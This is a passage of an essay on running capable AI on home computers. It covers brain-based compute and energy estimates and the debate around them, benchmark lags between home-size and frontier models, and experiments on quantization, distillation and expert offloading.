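In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. First, he raised his upper limit from 10 to 100 GB because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might take up 3 GB when compressed, and possibly much more. Second, he said he had confused the useful information in a brain with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong, before it finds out which are right.

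Byrnes kept his 75% and 85%, on the grounds that he had already allowed for errors of this size. That seems too relaxed for a claim about one graphics card. Ten gigabytes fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory and 100 GB do not. Most of the larger amount would have to go in the PC's main memory, and at 50 GB per second a full reading would take a second and a half, where the original estimate allowed a hundred readings per second. The case would then rest on how little of its memory a thinking system needs to consult at once. (The 100 GB is an upper limit, however, and the true figure may be far lower.)

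Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks far less hardware would be enough. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also would not be surprised if human researchers got it to run on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

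Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. A 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, about a thousandth of the example model's size, and he doubts that so little memory could hold the knowledge a person relies on. A chip that slow could not make up for the missing knowledge by working things out afresh each time. The brain estimate does not support Yudkowsky, but it cannot refute him either, because it gives an amount that is enough rather than the minimum.

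Others think Byrnes's estimate is much too low. When he wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the computing power a system would need to match humans, five years after such a system is first demonstrated. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has argued for about 1,000 FLOP per second per synapse, or about 10¹⁷ in total.

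### Sparse signals and terabytes of synapses

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Byrnes's essay that a graphics card cannot reach its rated speed on brain-like work. It reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, in which nearly every entry matters. Each neuron connects to only a small share of its neighbours, and at any instant most synapses carry no signal. Putting 10¹⁴ synapses into dense matrices would take at least 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zeros. Processing them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

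Cannell's second objection is about memory bandwidth, which already limits decode speed. A single mind handles one stream of thought, so the card has to read a weight from memory for every one or two operations. He estimates that this requires about one byte per FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so reaching that rate would take 100 cards.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated the memory needed to store the brain's connections. At one byte per connection, 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each would need 68 terabytes. That is 4,000 times the size of the example model and would fill more than 2,000 RTX 5090s. The engineer's own estimate was 960 data-centre cards at $25,000 each, or $24 million. Almost all of that cost comes from the need for memory, since about 17 cards could in theory do the arithmetic.

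Byrnes replied that both critics assume one stored number for every synapse, and that a sensible program would not copy the brain's wiring. In one model of the cortex that he cites, ten neighbouring synapses must receive signals together to have any effect, so the ten act as one connection. He also pointed out that models for language, speech, images and movement already work with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. The engineer conceded that the exact figure was probably unnecessary, but still doubted that everything would fit on one RTX 4090, and suggested loading specialised networks from storage as each task needed them.

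Cannell's better counterargument was that compact storage requires extra computation. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but the computer must run the entire network to work out a single point. With a larger, sparser data structure, it can look up the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses more synapses to save energy, and compressing its knowledge into 10 GB would require more arithmetic.

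Byrnes used GPT-3 to test whether the brain's bulky storage saves computation. If it does, the brain should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3 needs 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process and learn from one token, and that the brain's language areas need 3 × 10¹² FLOP for one thought lasting 0.3 seconds, which favours GPT-3 by a factor of ten. Cannell's figures were 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² for the brain, so he called it roughly a tie. Nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to one thought, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

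Evidence from later models supports Byrnes on storage. GPT-3 took up 350 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and the example model is far more capable at 17 GB. Useful language ability therefore needs far less than the tens of terabytes one might have inferred from the brain. This does not show that the abilities of a scientist like von Neumann would fit in 17 GB. One commenter fairly objected that Byrnes assumes the answer to the hardest part of the question when he uses a language model's size to measure what people know.

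Cannell is right about bandwidth for current models. Single-user decode performs four FLOP per byte read, so the RTX 4090's bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second supports about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, 25 times less than the 10¹⁴ in Byrnes's estimate. A program would have to perform about 100 operations on every byte it read to use 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is possible in prefill but not in decode. Byrnes's conclusion therefore requires either a new kind of algorithm or a true compute requirement well below 10¹⁴. He expects both, but the brain is poor evidence for either.

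### How close the brain is to the limits

If the brain wastes most of its energy, engineers might eventually build something equally capable that runs on a fraction of a watt. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for any conventional kind of computer.

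His calculation begins with the energy of a reliable bit, about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), or some 50 times the Landauer limit. He assumes that a wire uses this much per bit for every nanometre, and gets about 1 watt for all the signals along the brain's fibres. He then treats each synapse as a tiny analog multiplier. Analog signals are noisy, and averaging out the noise takes many charged particles:

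Particles per multiplication ≈ 2^(2 × bits of precision)

At eight bits, that is 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. The synapses would then need 0.1 to 1 watt in total. The two power requirements together come to a watt or two, compared with the roughly 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

Cannell estimates that graphics cards are only 10 to 100 times away from their own limits, so conventional hardware would have little room left to improve by the time it matched the brain. That would hurt the prospects for cheap local AI. Speed would add to the problem, since he calculates that a brain-like machine running a thousand times faster than the brain would use about 10 kilowatts.

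Memory is a further limit for someone with a single computer. Cannell thinks a 2021 graphics card could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A group of 1,000 cards could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of the same mind at once for about 1 kilowatt each. This relies on batching, so power per mind is that low only when a thousand streams of thought share each reading of the weights. For one mind, moving 10¹⁵ bits of weights from memory would take about 3,000 joules per pass, or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes a second. The brain avoids moving weights because its synapses both store them and calculate with them. Cannell expects AI to reach 10 watts per mind only with hardware that does the same.

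In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's physics. A machine needs a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but it can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so the unavoidable loss is only the Landauer limit. Cannell's minimum energy for wires does not follow from thermodynamics either, since moving a bit erases nothing. A digital circuit could in theory multiply two eight-bit numbers using 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog synapse uses about 6,000.

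Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that qualification, his figure for multiplication holds up rather well. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the limit of CMOS, about 210 attojoules for a four-bit operation, becomes 840 attojoules at eight bits, or some 5,000 electronvolts. That is close to Cannell's figure, even though they started from transistors and wires and he started from noise in synapses. The agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain their estimate is.

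Yudkowsky raised another objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 contest for a serious review of the claims. A single spike releases some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse, and thousands of ions flow through the cell membrane. The cell then has to pump them all back. He could not see how a process with so much redundancy could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that the synapse has to store a weight, multiply by it and adjust it precisely enough to learn, and that an analog device needs many particles to be that precise.

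That answer depends on the precision assumed for synapses. Cannell cites measurements of around five bits for synapses in one brain region. By his formula, five bits need only about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than eight bits. He argues that the more precise synapses dominate the total energy. Even so, changing the assumed precision by three bits can move this part of the limit by almost two orders of magnitude, more than the margin he claims for the brain as a whole.

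His figure for wires is also open to dispute. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes rejected the claim that chips already lose about as little energy in their wires as they ever will. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1, the lowest Ho and colleagues allow for, would reduce these losses by a factor of 49.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announced the results, makes the more basic criticism that the resources needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms do not measure how much computation the brain does. If most of what a synapse does is unnecessary for thinking, the brain could run synapses with nearly perfect efficiency and still be inefficient at doing science. Cannell's argument therefore sets a lower limit on the energy hardware needs to do what synapses do, but does not establish how much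 of that an AI needs to do.

### Energy as a cost and as a limit

Byrnes thinks the dispute matters little for AI's economic effects. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts and, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, cost $2 an hour to run, less than his local minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, except for robots, which have to carry their power supply. He added that at 20 kilowatts each, the world's entire energy production would support only 250 million such machines.

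Byrnes's answer is a good one for an employer renting an artificial worker from a data centre, but it doesn't help someone who wants to run one at home. Energy limits what a commodity computer can do long before electricity becomes a large expense. Twenty kilowatts is the combined capacity of 20 gaming PCs with 1,000-watt power supplies, and a phone that can use 10 watts has less power available than the brain uses.

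The energy gap between brains and computers also depends on how much of the brain's energy is counted. A person speaking two or three words a second uses about 8 joules of brain energy per word, while the RTX 5090 uses at most 5.5 joules per token at its theoretical top speed with the example model. By that measure, the card already matches the brain. But the brain also uses that energy to see, balance and keep itself alive, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports that active thought raises its energy use by only about 5%. Counting only that increase, about 1 watt, the brain uses 0.4 joules per word, less than a tenth of the card's figure. Neither comparison accounts for the quality of the words.

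The brain shows that human-level ability is physically possible on 20 watts. It uses about 10¹⁴ slow devices that each store and calculate, and no computer on sale is built that way. The brain's example also doesn't show that language models, or any other method now in use, can achieve the same ability on commodity chips. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will compensate with bigger machines.

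## Benchmark comparisons of models that fit on one machine

Models that people can already run at home are more direct evidence than the brain. Testing organisations give them the same tests as frontier models, and the results show how far the best model that fits on one gaming graphics card lags behind the frontier.

### A lag of six to twelve months in 2025

The research group Epoch AI made this comparison in August 2025. It first calculated how large a home-size model could be, assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter, a KV cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB of software overhead. The 24 GB RTX 4090 could hold about 27 billion parameters and the 32 GB RTX 5090 about 40 billion. The cache took roughly 7 GB, which was typical of older designs. The example model needs only half a gigabyte for the same number of tokens, so by the same calculation a 24 GB card can now hold about 40 billion parameters.

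Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models below those limits with the best models of any size. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the small models' top scores over time and another to the frontier models' top scores. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Several tests combined by the firm Artificial Analysis | 6.3 months |
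| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are partly the same measurement, because the index then included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. In a typical case, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024.

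Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag was longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed questions to tune for. This fits the warning, but LM Arena is only one measure, and developers can also tune a model to please its voters.

### The index in 2026

Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index several times since then, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out, according to The Decoder. The pseudonymous analyst datamager, who rebuilt the index on a constant scale, found that one version change moved the published scores by about 30% on average. Each row of this table therefore uses scores from a single version.

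| Index version | Best home-size model | Its score | Top score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3.0 (August 2025) | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 53 | 69 |
| 4.0 (April 2026) | Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 57 |
| 4.1 (August 2026) | Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | about 61 |
| 5.0 (December 2026) | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 | 65 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting overall and beat it 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

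In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026).

The example model was four to eight months behind the frontier when it was released on 14 August, and is seven to twelve months behind now. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 55 on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so the frontier had passed the example model's score of 52 nearly four months before its release. The upper limit comes from GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025 and led version 4.0 with 50 points. Version 4.1 was harder: an open-weight model had scored 51 on version 4.0, but none scored above 44 on version 4.1 in June. GPT-5.2 would almost certainly have scored below 52 on version 4.1, so the frontier reached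 that score after December.

A better home-size model came out on 4 December. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B runs in 18 GB of memory and scores 25 on version 5.0, five points above the example model and the highest score of any model with under 150 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it should also run much faster on the same machine. Its lag must be shorter than the example model's, but probably not by many months, because it gained only five points and the leader is 40 points ahead. The lag is probably still between six months and a year, much as Epoch AI found in 2025.

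The last row of the table is less encouraging. In the earlier rows, the best home-size model had between 74% and 85% of the top score. On version 5.0 it has 38%, against the 65 that Artificial Analysis gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The change of tests explains much of this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new version, which includes multi-week office projects, changes to real software and scientific research carried out through a command line. Artificial Analysis's page on Qwen3.8 27B gives the model's scores on both old and new tests:

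| Subject | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a command line | 79.8% (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 5.6% (Terminal-Bench 4.1) |
| Changes to real software | 34.2% (FrontierCode 1.1) | 14.9% (FrontierCode-AA 2.0) |
| Hard academic questions | 33.9% (Humanity's Last Exam) | 15.3% (HLE-Diamond) |

On Terminal-Bench-Science, the new research test, the model scored 0.5%.

The older versions of the index probably understated the gap between home-size and frontier models because they were easier, which left the best models no room to score higher. Version 5.0 may overstate the gap for someone with modest needs, since a score near zero on very hard tasks is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary ones. It is the better guide for anyone who wants to leave a model working alone on a long project, and home-size models are far behind on it. Expressing the version 5.0 gap as a lag in months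 would require the score of an older frontier model that also reached about 25.

Models that fit on smaller computers have improved too. The most common graphics memory in the Steam survey was 8 GB, enough for a four-bit model with 7 billion parameters. One such model, K2 Horizon 7B, scores 263 on a separate scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. On that scale, Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the two leading home-size models in April, scores 254, and the example model scores 303.

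### Open-weight models and home-size models

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated an overall gap of about three months in December.

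These figures describe the best open-weight models, which can have more than a trillion parameters. Kimi K3, which needs 1.4 TB of memory, scored 60 in August according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, about a point below the top score. The example model scored 8 points below Kimi K3, so it trailed the best open-weight models by nearly as much as it trailed the frontier.

Epoch AI's scores allow the same split in months. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a home-size model from February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. The open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B had scored 145.8 the previous July, and OpenAI's closed o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025. The home-size model was therefore at least ten months behind the frontier. About three of those months separated the closed model from the large open one, and seven separated the large open model from the small one. The estimate is rough because the confidence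 interval for the home-size model's score runs from 141 to 151, which could change the lag by several months in either direction.

The three-month figure is less informative for owners of smaller machines, but buying a bigger machine may not help much. At four bits, GLM-5.2 takes about 400 GB, so it would fit on the 512 GB version of Apple's M5 Ultra desktop, which costs over $15,000. It scored one point higher than the example model on the August index.

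### Public and private tests

Developers can download a public benchmark's questions. The answers may get into a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train the model on similar tasks until its score improves. Private benchmarks make both harder.

In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Tuning to public tests is the most likely explanation for the larger gap on private tests, but hosting may also contribute. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

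The benchmarks behind these figures were not specific to home-size models. If Epoch AI is right that developers tune small models more, the difference is probably at least as large for home-size models. Adding four months to a lag of six to twelve months would make it ten to sixteen months. Most published scores also come from copies that hosting companies run, and the four-bit version on a home computer may do slightly worse.

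### Scores that depend on long answers

A small model can partly make up for its size by reasoning at greater length. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 and generated 98 million tokens over the full index, while Gemma 4 31B scored 39 with 39 million. Someone running these models on a laptop might well prefer Gemma, accepting the slightly lower score for a shorter wait.

The smallest models rely on this most. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives a score of 32 for a model with 9 billion parameters and 27 for one with 4 billion, about the most that a phone can practically run. Each needed more than 200 million tokens. The 27-billion model scored 37 with its reasoning switched off, and needed only 25 million. Since decode requires reading every active parameter for each token, the total amount of reading is:

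Parameters read = active parameters × tokens generated

Without reasoning, the 27B model reads about 0.7 × 10¹⁸ parameters over the whole index. The 9B model has to read at least 1.8 × 10¹⁸ and the 4B model at least 0.8 × 10¹⁸, and both score lower. A smaller model therefore does not always read fewer parameters in total, although it may be the only one that fits on the machine. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, reads fewer still. It also scored 37, with reasoning, and needed 100 million tokens but read only 3 billion parameters for each, or 0.3 × 10¹⁸ in total.

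The example model also depends on long answers. On version 5.0 it scores 20 at its highest reasoning setting, using 128 million tokens, and 10 with reasoning off, using 37.5 million. At the highest setting, the average task takes 28 minutes even on Alibaba's servers, compared with a median of 16 minutes for models of similar size.

### Missing facts

Longer reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact it never learned, such as an obscure person's date of birth. Artificial Analysis measures factual recall with AA-Omniscience, a test that gives models no search tools. Wrong answers lower the score, so a model that often guesses wrong can score below zero.

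On the recall benchmark, Qwen3.5 27B scored -42 and Gemma 4 31B scored -45, while GPT-5 scored -10 at the same settings where the two models matched it on the overall index. Artificial Analysis concludes that recall improves with parameter count and that models below 32 billion parameters cannot close the gap with more reasoning. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, however, since the largest version of Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, is more than ten times as large as the 27B version and still scored only -30.

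The example model answers only 17.3% of the questions correctly on the current version of the test. It declines to answer 71% of the rest, which is about 59% of all the questions, and gets the remaining 24% or so wrong.

By those proportions, the model would get 76% right if it searched the web whenever it would otherwise decline and always found the right answer. This is an upper limit for that approach, because real searches sometimes fail. The other 24% would remain wrong, because the model answers those questions incorrectly instead of declining, and so would not search. Software can reduce that share by making the model search every time, but many of those searches would be unnecessary.

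A small model can do very well when it doesn't have to rely on memory, but the example model often failed even when given the right text. In AA-Briefcase, the test built on office projects, the model has no internet access but receives all the files it needs. The example model has a rating of 1,391 there, well above the 1,000 of GPT-5.5 at its medium setting. On GDP.pdf, which supplies long professional documents in full, it met every requirement in only 16.4% of attempts.

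Search can probably supply most missing facts that a user would look up by name, such as dates, prices and technical specifications. It helps less with background knowledge, because a model cannot search for information without first identifying it as relevant. Search also adds processing time. On an ordinary desktop processor, 8,000 tokens of retrieved web pages would add several minutes of prefill.

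## Experiments on making large models fit small machines

Researchers measure how much ability a model loses when compressed to fit a home computer by giving the original and the compressed copy the same tests. They use similar experiments to find how much faster a model runs with other methods, such as keeping part of it on disk or guessing several tokens at once.

### How quantization rounds a model

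Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest of a few permitted values. The program divides the parameters into groups, often of 64 or 128, and gives each group one scale:

Stored integer = parameter ÷ scale, rounded

Restored parameter = stored integer × scale

In a simple four-bit format the integers run from −7 to 7, and the scale is the largest parameter in the group divided by 7. If the largest is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, so the program stores 0.62 as 6 and restores it as 0.60. With only two or three levels, a scale based on the largest parameter would suit the others badly, so the program uses the group's average size, here 0.42. For a group of four parameters the results are:

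| Format | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.04 | −0.70 | none |
| Four bits | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.02 |
| Three levels (ternary) | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| One bit | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.24 |

One unusually large parameter stretches the scale and makes the whole group coarser. Smaller groups limit the damage, but each scale usually takes 16 bits of its own:

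Bits per parameter = bits per stored value + 16 ÷ group size

Four-bit values in groups of 64 therefore take 4.25 bits each, and one-bit values in groups of 128 take 1.125.

Plain rounding treats every parameter alike. GPTQ instead runs sample text through the model and chooses the rounded values that change each layer's output least. AWQ, also a common method, protects the parameters that affect the output most. Quantization-aware training rounds the parameters during training, so the model learns to work with the rounded values.

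### From eight bits to three

Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, trained small models at several precisions and fitted a formula for how much of a model's capacity survives:

Effective share of parameters = 1 − e^(−bits ÷ 3.32)

At 8.25 bits per parameter, a model does about as well as a full-precision model with 92% as many parameters. That figure falls to 72% at 4.25 bits, 49% at 2.25 and 31% at 1.25. Eight bits is therefore safe but wasteful when memory is short, because a 4.25-bit model of the same size in gigabytes has about one and a half times the effective capacity.

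Most people who run models at home use ones that were compressed after training. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several compression methods on three models. At 16 bits, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 74.8 on six reasoning benchmarks. Its four-bit versions averaged between 74.1 and 77.3, but these differences aren't meaningful because most of the benchmarks had only 100 questions. At three bits, the choice of method made a large difference. GPTQ averaged 74.7, while two other methods averaged 68.4 and 64.4.

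The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more sensitive to quantization. It averaged 72.5 at 16 bits and 71.6 with four-bit GPTQ, but plain rounding to four bits lowered the average to 61.2, and three-bit AWQ lowered it to 45.7. On three general benchmarks of common sense and knowledge, the three-bit AWQ version lost only 3.3 points, so someone who tried it on a few easy questions would probably not notice anything wrong.

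Compression can also make a model generate longer reasoning. With GPTQ, the 30B model's reasoning was 4% longer at four bits and 19% longer at three, while the 4B model's was 12% and 49% longer. Going from four bits to three makes the file about a quarter smaller, so a model can generate each token up to 1.32 times as fast. But the 4B model then needs 1.33 times as many tokens, which cancels the gain. The 30B model would still finish about 13% sooner. In one of Lian and colleagues' timed runs, the 4B model took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 at four, although the four-bit software generated each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

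Careful preparation recovers part of the loss. GPTQ needs sample text, and when Lian and colleagues used worked mathematics instead of Wikipedia articles, the three-bit 4B model's average accuracy rose from 28% to 65% and its reasoning fell from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Quantization-aware training achieved 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens, close to the original model's 73% with 8,500 tokens.

### Two bits and below

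The most useful comparison for the example model comes from PrismML, a company founded by researchers from Caltech. It compressed Qwen3.6 27B, the example's predecessor, and ran 15 benchmarks on five versions with the same hardware and settings. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* gives the results:

| Version | Actual bits per parameter | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
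| Ordinary "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| Ordinary "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

Ordinary model files use more bits per parameter than their labels state. The example model, at 17 GB, also uses about five bits per parameter, so it probably loses almost no quality.

The ordinary two-bit version scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Ternary Bonsai's 88.1. But on AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored only 57.5, compared with Ternary Bonsai's 87.5. Ordinary rounding does the most damage to long chains of reasoning, perhaps because a small early error can spoil every later step.

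Bonsai 27B loses different abilities first. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* breaks the scores down:

| Ability | Unmodified | Ternary | 1-bit | Rise in errors at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 77% |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 60% |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 57% |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 58% |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 47% |
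| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70% |

PrismML describes mathematics and coding as nearly untouched. For mathematics, that is fair when measured in percentage points, but the error rate rises from 4.7% for the original model to 8.3% for the one-bit version. Tool use loses the most points, which particularly hurts agents. If a job required three tool-use tasks in a row to succeed, and each succeeded independently, the original would finish 51% of jobs and the one-bit version 29%.

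In exchange, the one-bit version fits on a phone. An app on a 12 GB iPhone can use about 6 GB of memory, and this version runs on an iPhone 17 Pro at 11 tokens per second, according to PrismML. The ternary version does not fit because current software stores each three-level value in two bits, which brings the file to 7.2 GB.

Is a large model at one bit better than a smaller one at four? Maskey and colleagues tested this by training three models that each need about 7.8 GB:

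| Benchmark | 4B at 16 bits | 12B at 4 bits | 31B at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Tokens per second | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Going from 16 bits to four produced nearly all the benefit. Going from four bits to one helped with programming, but slowed the model down and slightly reduced two of the four scores. Training the 31B model also took over twice as much computation.

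Other studies disagree about the best precision. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that one-bit models lose a lot of accuracy, while ternary, two-bit and three-bit models perform about equally well and often beat four-bit ones. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) found four-bit parameters close to lossless and estimated that going from four bits to one gives about a twofold improvement, half what the fourfold cut in bits might suggest. *QuEST* (2025), which also quantized intermediate results, found four bits best once a model has seen enough training data.

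The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Maskey and colleagues trained their 31B model on only about five tokens per parameter, far fewer than commercial models get. A model can do without most of its bits if it has learned little, but probably not if it has learned as much as its parameters can hold. If so, one-bit results from short training runs overstate how well one-bit weights would work in the models people want to use.

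Very small models do badly at two bits per weight. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with a billion parameters averaged 61.2 on eight tests at four bits, 55.5 at three and 41.6 at two. A model an eighth of its size scored 47.5 at four bits, so the smaller model is the better choice when memory is that limited.

On this evidence, models keep their ability down to about four bits per weight with ordinary methods, and larger models keep it down to about three with a good method. Bonsai shows that a 27B model remains useful well below two bits, at a loss of five to nine points. I don't expect a lossless one-bit model soon, because even the most favourable studies show sharply diminishing returns.

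### Distillation

Distillation trains a model that is already small, called the student, on the outputs of a larger one. The student can learn from text that the larger model has written. It can also learn to match the larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, which provides much more information than the one token that came next.

In a controlled test reported in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error on reasoning problems and another on solutions written by R1. The first solved 47% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the second solved 72.6%. Because the models were the same size, the second needed no more memory or time per token than the first.

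Distillation can train a small model to work through problems, but it probably cannot close the gap in factual recall between small and large models, because the small model can store facts only in its own parameters.

### Mixture of experts and offloading

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into sub-networks called experts. For every token, a small router in each layer scores the experts and picks a few. According to Helix, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 512 experts in a layer and uses ten of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. NVIDIA lists the model's main part at 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active per token.

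A mixture of experts generates text faster than an ordinary model of similar size but needs more memory. wal.sh's *Qwen3.6 and the KV Cache Constraint* compares two models from the same family. The ordinary 27B model scored 77.2 on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and takes 17 GB at four bits. The 35B mixture of experts scored 73.4, takes 22 GB and generates text about three times as fast. That is well short of the theoretical ninefold gain from using only a ninth as many parameters per token.

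Since most experts are idle at any moment, they don't all need the fastest memory. Offloading keeps the parts that every token uses on the graphics card and leaves some or all of the experts in the PC's main memory, where the main processor can run them. In *Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090*, Thomas (2026) fitted the entire model on a 24 GB card and got 120 tokens per second, but this left room for only 50,000 tokens of context. Moving the experts of 12 of the 40 layers to main memory made room for the full 262,144 tokens.

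The choice of which parts of a model to keep in main memory affects its speed. Hardware Corner's *GPT-OSS 120B* describes running a 120-billion-parameter model on the same type of card with whole layers, including attention, left in main memory. The model generated 0.9 tokens per second.

Strata, a free program by the developer Niko1221, manages the split while the model runs. It uses the card's memory as a cache for the experts that the router picks most often, and keeps the full set in main memory. Hackaday reports that Strata runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 50 to 90 tokens per second on a 12 GB RTX 5070, in a PC with at least 32 GB of main memory and 80 GB of free storage.

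Strata relies heavily on the cache. On the minimum machine, the card and main memory together hold 44 GB, so each of the 125 billion parameters can take at most 2.8 bits. At that size, the 6 billion active parameters take up about 2.1 GB per token, and main memory at 50 GB per second could supply enough data for 24 tokens per second. To reach 50 to 90 tokens per second, the card must supply roughly 55% to 80% of the data read for each token, though it holds barely a quarter of the model. Speculative decoding, which Strata also uses, lowers that requirement somewhat.

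Strata is impressively fast, but it uses 2.8-bit precision, at which the ordinary version of Qwen3.6 27B lost 12 points. Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better, so the loss may be smaller here. Hackaday's writer found that the model was helpful with code but gave a confused account of who had founded Hackaday.

DwarfStar, by the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, rounds more selectively. It runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. It rounds only the experts that the router chooses among to about two bits. These experts make up most of the file, and everything else keeps its original precision. *DwarfStar* lists speeds on an M5 Max MacBook Pro of 39 tokens per second with a short context and 28 with a context of 65,000 tokens.

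Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, says it is the first local model he has used for serious work that he would normally give to Claude or GPT. An experienced programmer's judgment is some evidence of the model's quality, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, and he still had quality benchmarks on his to-do list.

### Why the disk is too slow

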